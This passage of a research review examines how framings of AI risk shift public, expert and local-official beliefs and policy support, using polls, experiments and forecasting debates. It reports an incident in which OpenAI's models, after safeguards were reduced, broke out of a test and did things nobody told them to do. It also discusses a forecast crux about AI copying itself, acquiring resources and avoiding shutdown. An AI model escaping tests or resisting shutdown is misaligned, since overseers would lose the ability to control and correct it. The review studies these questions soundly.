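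A real opponent could argue more effectively by disputing the incident itself. In Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, published in September 2026, Anirudh Dinesh argues that the incident was a chain of poor human decisions, not a rogue AI escaping. The two descriptions are partly compatible, since OpenAI chose to reduce the safeguards and the models then did things nobody told them to do. But they lead listeners to different conclusions. Someone who hears Dinesh's version may decide OpenAI needs better engineers and see no reason to fear more capable machines.

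The August groups heard the incident in a script that favored regulation, and Engagious does not report testing a reply like this one. In the early version of the AI Impacts survey, arguments presented with objections lowered more estimates of the risk than they raised. A persuasive example could have the same effect once people hear a different explanation of it.

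## Does a framing change trust and support for policy?

People can believe a warning about AI and still not want a new law. A frightening message may have less effect at each step of the process campaigners often assume, in which AI seems more dangerous, people trust AI companies less, and they then support rules for those companies. In one of the larger experiments, a message changed beliefs about AI about five times as much as it changed support for regulation. Polls show bigger swings, mostly because pollsters changed the policies they asked about.

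### Eight questions about federal oversight

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026. Support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight questions. The table shortens the full wording in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

| Oversight option | Alternative | For oversight | Against |
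|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security measures for the most advanced models | No regulation of AI systems | 78% | 8% |
| A bill that makes companies test the most powerful systems before release | Oppose | 71% | 13% |
| More active government review before release | Helping companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review before release, similar to that for new drugs | Stepping in mainly after problems occur | 68% | 20% |
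| Formal review before release | Oppose | 65% | 19% |
| Required review before release | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Safety standards set by the government | Safety standards set by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Testing by government experts for national security risks | Oppose | 59% | 23% |

The eight "framings", as the institute calls them, also describe different policies. In the top row, companies must build in protections, and the only alternative is no rules. In the bottom row, government experts test the models themselves. A voter could want companies to have legal duties without wanting officials to examine their products, so wording alone does not explain the 19-point range.

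Four of the questions describe nearly the same policy, a government review before release. One compares it with drug approval, one sets it against faster development, one contrasts it with voluntary review, and one just asks whether people support or oppose it. The results range from 65 to 69 percent, and chance could explain the differences. Wording seems to have mattered little when the policy stayed about the same. But if the same people answered all four questions, they may have repeated their answers to be consistent. The institute says it gave some wordings to separate parts of the sample, but its toplines list no subsample sizes for these questions.

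A cleaner test would propose the same review to everyone and vary only the reason given, such as bioweapons for one group and loss of control for another.

### Changing the alternative

Support for a policy can also fall sharply when only the alternative changes. The institute asked people about banning new data centers in their own communities. Fifty-seven percent chose the ban when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, but 38 percent did when the alternative was data centers whose AI systems had to meet safety rules.

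Answers to the two questions could differ even if nobody changed their mind. A voter who likes regulated data centers best and unregulated ones least would choose a ban over unregulated data centers but reject it in favor of regulated ones.

The difference was even larger for a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban, but 21 percent chose it when the alternative was mandatory safeguards. Supporters and opponents of a ban could each quote an accurate figure from the same poll. A campaign that presents the choice as a ban or nothing may therefore lose much of its support once a politician proposes something in between.

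### Reasons for caution about the totals

The institute wrote and reviewed its own questions, and it presents the results as evidence that a majority supports mandatory standards. It says it paired options with their strongest objections, but the question that produced 78 percent support contains no argument against rules, while the option in favor of them mentions bioweapons and AI that evades human control. According to one chart's heading, every oversight measure tested cleared 65 percent among Republicans, but in the toplines, four of the eight measures in the table received between 61 and 64 percent.

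These problems don't overturn the main finding. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey in which 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 percent said too much.

The AI Policy Institute also used opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys. Its margin of error of 4.2 points does not account for ways these volunteers may differ from other voters. Weighting corrects for differences in age, education or past votes, but not for an unusual interest in technology. In 2023 YouGov repeated some of the institute's questions and got similar results, but YouGov's panel also consists of volunteers.

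The highest figures in the survey come from statements that people could only agree or disagree with. For example, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Some people tend to agree with any statement they read. Another item, which 84 percent agreed with, began with a claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and ended with a recommendation for Congress, so people could not answer the two parts separately.

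A 2023 survey gives a rough idea of how strong the pull toward agreement is. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports how 1,099 Americans rated both "I support" and "I oppose" government regulation that slows down AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. Consistent answers to the two statements would add up to 8, but the averages were 4.90 and 3.40, which add up to 8.30. The pull was therefore about 0.15 points per statement, far too small to produce a majority of 86 percent.

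### Good and bad news about energy

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, kept the policies constant and randomly varied what people read. They analyzed responses from 2,142 Americans recruited through the online platform Prolific. Some participants read that AI could greatly reduce energy use and emissions from buildings. Others read that AI's electricity use could rival that of countries such as the Netherlands. A control group read neither text. All the questions in the table used scales from −100 to 100.

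| Outcome | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The negative text moved beliefs by 29 points but support for regulation by only 5. If the groups were equal in size, 5 points is roughly 0.1 standard deviations. The control group's support for regulation already averaged 42, well above the neutral point of zero, but it could still have risen much further.

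According to the abstract, the positive text lowered support for regulation, but that result missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069). The researchers had predicted the direction of each effect and used one-sided tests, which are easier to pass. With a two-sided test, the negative text's effect on support for regulation would have narrowly missed the threshold too. Since both effects went in the predicted direction, a small real effect is more likely than none, though the evidence isn't strong.

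Support for subsidies moved much more after the positive text. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this is because the text and the subsidy both concerned energy use in buildings. If they are right, people apply a message mainly to policies on the same subject. A warning about chatbots and teenagers might then raise support for age limits but have little effect on support for weapons tests. That would be a problem for campaigners who hope warnings about near-term harms will lead to broader rules.

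The negative text did have a wider effect than the positive text in one respect. It lowered people's expectations of AI's impact on humanity in general by 10.5 points, while the positive text did not clearly raise them.

Half of the texts credited their facts to a scientist and half to a news article. The choice of source detectably changed only one outcome, people's preference for an AI-enabled refrigerator. But the scientist had no name, party or financial interest, so the result is weak evidence about how people would respond to a warning from an AI executive or a senator.

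### Do people want rules because they are afraid?

Surveys show a much stronger link between fear of AI and support for policy than experiments do. Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk by combining four questions about the risk of extinction and of harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations. They then estimated how perceived risk and trust were related to support for slowing AI down and for the stronger policy of banning some advanced AI. The table shows how many standard deviations support changed for a one-standard-deviation increase in each factor on the left, holding the other factors and demographic traits constant.

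| Factor | Slowing AI down | Banning some advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | No clear relationship |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of support for both policies, but this does not show that making people more afraid would make them more supportive. Someone who wants AI stopped for religious or economic reasons may rate its dangers highly to match that position. A general unease about technology could also lead people both to rate the dangers highly and to support the policies. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that their data could not test causation.

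A tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content may also inflate the link. Agreeing with any statement about risk or bans raised the score for that topic, so people with this tendency would score high on both. The slowdown score included one reversed statement, which offsets the tendency, and was somewhat less strongly related to perceived risk.

Suppose, though, that the whole relationship were causal. Headlines about extinction raised the perceived danger by about 0.25 standard deviations in the Zurich experiments. Multiplying the two figures gives the expected rise in support for slowing AI down:

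0.25 × 0.49 ≈ 0.12 standard deviations.

Researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. If only half the relationship were causal, they would need more than 4,000. The need for such large samples may be why results on policy look inconsistent. All of Roniger's articles raised support for a federal regulator, while forecasts of job losses raised support for none of the policies tested.

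Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, again found a link between perceived risk and support for regulation, this time among 14,239 people in seven countries. Their survey included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical policies whose features vary at random. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that aimed at safety than one that aimed at innovation. This preference was stronger among those who saw AI as risky, but that difference is a correlation because the experiment didn't randomly assign how risky people thought AI was.

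### What happens to trust

The coefficient for trust in government was positive only when Bullock and colleagues compared people with similar trust in AI companies and AI itself. In a simple comparison, people who reported more trust in governments were less supportive of slowing AI down, with a correlation of −0.28. They also tended to trust AI companies and AI more. Greater confidence in all these institutions might therefore go with less demand for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant relationship between support for regulation and trust in either government or technology firms.

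In studies that measure trust as an outcome, people tend to lose trust in whatever the message criticizes. Trust in government fell in the British experiment on public services, and trust in safety testing fell among readers of the danger packet.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested risk notices that people saw while using chatbots. During the week with notices, participants rated the chatbots' answers as less correct than they had for the month before, but their overall trust in chatbots fell by a negligible 0.07 points. The two correctness ratings covered different periods, so the notices may not be the only reason for the drop. Still, people can apparently become more careful with individual answers without losing trust in chatbots in general.

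Many people distrust the industry before they see any warning. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 43 percent of adults thought the AI industry's proposals for regulation were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and a third were unsure. A company that warns of danger and proposes rules may therefore raise both concern about AI and suspicion of its proposal.

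### Safety against the race with China

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,702 registered voters that Change Research ran in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if this meant giving up the American lead in AI. Opponents of strict rules often argue that regulation would let China overtake the United States. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, though by a smaller margin than among Democrats and independents.

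This result shows what people choose when they face the trade-off, but not how much mentioning China lowers support. A poll that mentioned China to only half of the sample could measure that effect.

Voters may still care about the race despite this result. In an earlier Change Research poll, a majority wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent of adults said American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, and another 34 percent said somewhat important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people more familiar with AI considered leadership more important.

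Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a poll in which more people supported guardrails than believed America must lead China in technology. A coalition of creative organizations that campaigns on AI paid for the poll.

The trade-off also assumes that the United States leads in AI, which few Americans believe. Pew Research Center found that 12 percent thought the United States was ahead in developing AI, 36 percent thought China was, and a third were unsure. Someone who thinks China is ahead may see little to lose from regulation or may feel more urgency about catching up, and we can't tell which from their answer to a question about "ceding the lead."

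Competition with China can also be an argument for some safety measures. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 70 percent supported cybersecurity requirements meant to keep foreign governments from obtaining advanced AI technology. Fifty-five percent supported shared safety standards with other countries, in a question that included opponents' warning that China would continue without restrictions. The two policies differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that rivalry may raise support for rules that keep technology in the country and lower it for rules that require cooperation.

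In an experiment from before ChatGPT, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* directly tested messages about the AI race. Americans read that their country should stay ahead of China, that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war, or that AI should serve all of humanity instead of destroying civilization. Most of the messages changed little, but the arms race warning, which quoted Elon Musk, lowered agreement with more military investment in AI by a reported 27 percent.

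It did not clearly raise support for cooperating with China. The message about humanity, which also mentioned catastrophic war but quoted Stephen Hawking, had no clear effect on support for either policy. With three messages and two outcomes, one significant result could be partly due to chance. People's views on military investment and cooperation were almost unrelated, so many Americans apparently did not see the two policies as a trade-off until someone presented them that way.

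The argument about competing with China may be more persuasive in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who calls it an "open secret" that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done.

### Does party change the effect?

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, both parties favored oversight, but they differed more when a proposal was stricter. Given a choice between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans chose the ban. On the question about an off switch, the gap was 5 points. The institute calls partisan differences negligible and says the widest gap was 11 points, on export controls, but its topline results show wider ones.

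The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a larger gap, with 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans saying the government had done too little to regulate AI. Views differed even more by people's outlook on AI. Among those who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country, 83 percent wanted the government to do more, compared with 43 percent of those who expected a very positive impact.

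These figures show each party's starting views, but not whether a message changes one party's views more than another's. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made no difference to which kinds of AI regulation people preferred, but their experiment varied the policies, not the arguments for them.

Party affiliation could affect support for AI policy more as politicians take sides. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 people in the United States and Canada by the political scientist Sophie Borwein and colleagues. People who saw AI as an economic threat preferred policies to prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and other help with adapting. These beliefs already followed political divisions, which could make it easier for politicians to turn AI into a partisan issue.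 The survey did not test whether people's support for a measure changes when they learn their own party's position on it.

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. This is probably because a Republican administration would be doing the regulating. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want federal rules for AI but less likely to trust the government to enforce them.

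## What changes the judgment of AI researchers and officials?

AI researchers and public officials have more influence than most people over how companies build AI and how governments control it. But they are harder to recruit, so studies of them tend to be small and often don't randomize what participants read. The best evidence that a description changes researchers' judgment comes from differently worded survey questions about the same danger.

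### Asking about extinction in different ways

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The survey included three versions of a question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and no respondent saw more than one.

| What causes the outcome | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
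|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

The version about control uses the rogue-machine framing. It covers only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, but researchers gave it a higher probability. In 2023 the averages differed by 3.2 percentage points, or about 0.13 standard deviations, a gap that chance would produce less than 1 percent of the time. The 2022 results differed in the same direction. One possible explanation is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. The doubled median overstates the difference, because people favor round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to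 10 percent.

Nearly everyone also answered a broader question, which asked them to assume that AI able to outperform people across the board will exist, and to divide 100 percent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The extremely bad category, with human extinction as its example, received 9 percent on average. That was lower than the average for any of the three extinction questions, even though the category covered more than extinction and respondents were told to assume powerful AI. Listing good outcomes beside the bad ones apparently lowered the estimate.

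This gives some support to the researchers who complained to Scientific American about how the survey framed its questions. But the median answer to each of these questions was at least 5 percent, so the choice of question doesn't explain why so many researchers take the risk seriously.

Wording had a larger effect on forecasts of timing. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers in which year AI would reach a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at everything, and asked others how likely this was by certain years. These are equivalence frames because they are two ways of asking for the same forecast. The 50 percent point was 17 years away in answers to the first question and 34 years away in answers to the second.

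Some researchers saw a definition of AI safety research that included work on bias in AI models, a near-term harm, as an example. They were no more likely to want society to prioritize safety research than those who saw the definition without it. With 1,329 respondents, the comparison rules out an effect much above 0.15 standard deviations.

The answer format may matter most. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a 2023 survey in which the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. The examples may have mattered as much as the format, because they showed people what a very small probability looks like.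 AI Impacts asked researchers for percentages, so the format could also account for part of their 5 percent estimate.

Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still described the results as "coming soon".

### Liking a text and changing one's mind

Several people have tried to find out which AI safety materials win over machine-learning researchers. An early attempt was the 2022 pilot *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* by Vael Gates and Collin Burns, who asked roughly 28 randomly selected authors from three leading conferences to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. Participants rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

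A series of blog posts by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked first, followed by a talk by Gates and an article by the language researcher Sam Bowman. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why AI might not share its makers' goals ranked second to last, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power ranked last. Participants wanted empirical evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

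None of the three ratings measures a changed belief. Readers pointed this out in the LessWrong discussion of the pilot, and one observed that Steinhardt's posts contain little about AI risk and are therefore easy to agree with. Carlsmith and Cotra argued more directly that catastrophe is a risk. The ranking may therefore reflect what the texts claim rather than how well they present it. Everyone also read the texts in the same order and knew who had written them, so an author's fame could have raised a text's ratings. The gap between the top two, 5.7 against 5.4 on the seven-point liking scale, could easily be due to chance.

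Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to testing persuasion by randomly assigning texts and asking participants about their beliefs before and after reading. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 responded. Most of those emailed had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, about 100 were doctoral students and roughly 20 were LinkedIn contacts. Most of the AI safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field also attended.

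Each participant read one of four short texts:

- an essay by Stuart Russell on why a capable AI system might pursue the wrong goals
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- an older warning by Bill Joy that dealt mainly with other technologies
- a *WIRED* article on blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as the control because it avoided existential risk

Participants found Russell's essay the most plausible and convincing, although it had ranked only in the middle in the 2022 pilot. Concern about catastrophe rose slightly after the readings, but not significantly, and the four texts had similar effects. One participant complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected to predicting the future by extending the line on a graph.

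The survey was too small to establish that experts hold coherent worldviews that resist new arguments, which is how Field interprets the small changes. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. If Field compared only the final answers to two texts, an effect would have to be about 0.85 standard deviations to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. That is roughly three times the effect of extinction headlines on the public in the Zurich experiments. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive, but it could still have missed an effect of ordinary size.

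### Does knowing the arguments make experts more worried?

Field's larger claim is that many experts doubt the danger because they don't know the research on it. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. A third had never heard of the alignment problem (how to make AI reliably pursue human values) or knew only the name. The same was true of 58 percent for scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) and 63 percent for instrumental convergence (the tendency of systems with very different goals to want the same means, such as staying switched on). Only 21 percent knew instrumental convergence fairly well or well, a figure the abstract wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it.

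Participants also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows six of them, shortened.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
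| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AI that surpasses the best scientists is too far off to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Field sorts these views into two outlooks, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. The answers are correlated, but many people fit neither outlook neatly. Since 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 43 percent thought people overstate the risk, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both.

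Experts who knew AI safety terms tended to see more danger. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent believed we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of those unfamiliar with it. Experts who knew the term instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that people overstate catastrophe, but this relationship was weaker, with a correlation of −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief.

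A few safety researchers could account for much of this difference. The published averages are consistent with a group of only seven safety researchers, none of whom agreed that we can always turn AI off. About 25 participants knew of scalable oversight, and 15 percent of them, or roughly four people, agreed. If all seven safety researchers were among the 25, then about four of the other 18 agreed, or 22 percent. In a sample of this size, the difference between 22 and 41 percent could be due to chance.

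Even a solid correlation wouldn't show that teaching experts the concepts would make them more worried, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Someone can also know an idea without knowing its name. Half of the participants expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, although most didn't know the term for the argument behind that prediction.

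### Eight weeks of argument

Field's participants spent about five minutes on their texts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gave a smaller group two months, in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which included 11 people skeptical about AI catastrophe and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were specialists. The concerned participants included AI safety researchers, many of whom were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

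*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier tournament run by the institute, four months of discussion didn't materially change the forecasts of specialists or superforecasters, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Some critics blamed a lack of serious engagement. This time the median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants debated online, questioned outside experts and met in pairs every two weeks to summarize each other's views.

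They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for a million years. It excluded a world in which billions of people live on under AI control.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
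| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved toward the concerned group. Setting aside one corrected typo, five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs, but the debate explains little of this change. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, so that lower forecast reflects little added optimism. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose, and one gave no reason.

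#### Looking for cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's forecast. The answer to each had to be known by about 2030. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on 33 of them.

For each question, a participant estimated how likely a "yes" was and what their forecast of catastrophe would be after a "yes". The forecast after a "no" follows from those two numbers, because the possible new forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out to the current one. In one of the project's examples, a concerned person starts at 25 percent and gives a crux a 20 percent chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower their forecast to 6.2 percent and a "no" would raise it to 29.7 percent:

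0.20 × 6.2 + 0.80 × 29.7 ≈ 25.

The answer has a 20% chance of moving this person by 18.8 points and an 80% chance of moving them by 4.7 points, which averages 7.5 points. A shocking event that almost certainly won't happen scores low on this measure because it is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, so such a finding would worry them. The concerned group would be reassured if there were no such finding, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. Yet participants expected the answer to shrink a typical gap between a skeptic and a concerned participant only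 from 22.7 to about 21.5 points. Progress in many other AI abilities and AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes, though they feature in many public debates.

#### What they disagreed about

The skeptics and the concerned participants agreed on more than their other forecasts suggest. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life miserable within the next thousand years, compared with 40 percent for the median concerned participant.

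The two groups disagreed much more about timing. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop deadly goals, whether an advanced AI could kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the gap in their risk estimates. The skeptics' median probability that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was still only 1 percent, compared with 32 percent for the concerned group.

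The two groups reached these judgments from different starting points. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, each of which might fail. Concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had wiped out many other species.

Some skeptics gave low forecasts but still took the danger seriously, so they could support the same laws as people whose forecasts were much higher. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance.

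#### Why so little movement?

Misunderstanding is probably not the main reason. In a final survey, each group listed the other side's best arguments much as that side did. But a few participants still felt misunderstood, and people can summarize an argument accurately without appreciating its strength.

Even perfectly open-minded skeptics should be expected to change their forecasts only slightly, partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever raising that forecast to 1 percent. Events before 2030 can also provide only limited evidence about the rest of the century.

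The institute also chose people because they disagreed sharply, and the skeptics had already spent months on the same question in the tournament, so they had less to learn from hearing the main arguments again. The project had no comparison group that made forecasts for eight weeks without debating. It shows that people with firm views can still disagree after a long debate, but an engineer who has never considered the subject might react quite differently.

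Small shifts in belief are common when scholars work with their intellectual opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had done so, about 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer.

Participants also thought that learning whether their peers had changed their minds would be highly informative. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a trusted colleague's change of view suggests that new evidence has appeared. It may also be easier to change the minds of a whole professional circle at once than one member at a time.

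### Forecasts since the debate

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger panel of AI experts and superforecasters at regular intervals. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier, although nobody had assigned them a new argument. Progress in AI is a likely cause, but a panel without a control group can't establish that.

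Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a survey from May and June 2026 about the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Much of the apparent disagreement about danger may therefore be disagreement about how capable AI will become. These figures aren't comparable with the 2023 forecasts, which concerned a far more extreme outcome.

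The panel answered before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test. That incident does not meet the METR crux, which also required an AI to copy itself and acquire resources. But the skeptics of 2023 said this kind of real demonstration would influence them, and repeating the survey could show whether this one did.

### Are voters more worried than experts?

The same warning may sound modest to a voter and exaggerated to a researcher if they start from different beliefs. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared 120 AI experts with 400 registered US voters, using responses from October 2023. Both groups rated the impact of 18 risks and their likelihood over the next decade or two. The risks ranged from biased decisions and monopolies to terrorist weapons and extinction.

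Voters rated the risks as more likely and more severe than experts did, and the gap in severity was about twice as large as the gap in likelihood. They differed most from experts on misuse, such as terrorist attacks with AI weapons, which they considered especially damaging. They also thought existential risks were more likely than experts did. Both groups considered existential outcomes less likely than economic or ethical harms, but much worse if they happened. More voters than experts wanted to slow AI down, while the largest share of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks.

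The experts may not be typical of their field. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 conference authors and got 120 participants (1.5 percent). The 118 who finished had an average age of 32, and 99 of them were men. The voters averaged 44 and were more evenly split by sex. Since women were slightly more concerned about AI in the Clearer Thinking survey, part of the gap between experts and voters may reflect the makeup of the groups rather than differences in knowledge.

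*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared how 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public judged 71 possible developments, including beneficial ones such as AI that creates many jobs. Overall, experts thought the developments were more likely than the public did, and saw less risk and more benefit in them. Experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging whether a development was good, so an expert and a layperson who agree on the size of a danger may still disagree about whether to accept it. The groups differed noticeably over AI that decides legal cases or makes political decisions, and were closer on medical diagnosis and criminal uses.

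On at least one measure, experts are more pessimistic than the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent, so campaigners can't assume that experts will find every warning exaggerated. Respondents expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure to be the most common causes. The question named a specific event with a fairly low threshold, and people who follow the technology may find it easier to think of ways it could happen. The two surveys also come from different years and different panels, so they don't show that opinion reversed.

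### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials of counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and again in spring 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| View | 2022 (524 officials) | 2023 (504 officials) |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
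| Democrats who agree | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who agree | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is far too large to be sampling error, and it is larger than the effect of any single message on the public's policy support in the experiments. But the researchers did not vary what officials read, so ChatGPT, news coverage, warnings from scientists and lobbying could all have contributed. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences. The survey is evidence that officials' views can change quickly, but not that a particular framing changed them.

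Support rose 25 points among Republicans and 9 among Democrats, partly because Republican support started lower. As a share of the distance to full support, the difference was much smaller, at 44 percent for Republicans and 36 percent for Democrats.

Officials also supported some remedies much more than others. Across the two surveys, 80 percent thought stricter data privacy rules would be beneficial, 76 percent favored retraining for workers, and 72 percent favored rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Only 24 percent favored a universal basic income, and 58 percent opposed it. A warning about lost jobs might therefore persuade these officials to support retraining more easily than direct payments.

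Among the officials, 52 percent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 percent thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Officials with little information may be easier to influence than the forecasters who had studied the question for months. To find out, researchers would have to send randomly chosen officials different accounts of the same danger and compare their decisions, because opening an email or attending a briefing shows interest but not necessarily a change of mind.

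## Which framings match the dangers researchers study?

Officials who picture a terrorist with a chatbot will write a different law from officials who picture software that ignores its instructions. A persuasive framing can therefore lead to the wrong policy if it describes the danger inaccurately. One way to check a framing's accuracy is to list the steps in the closest threat model and see which ones the framing covers.

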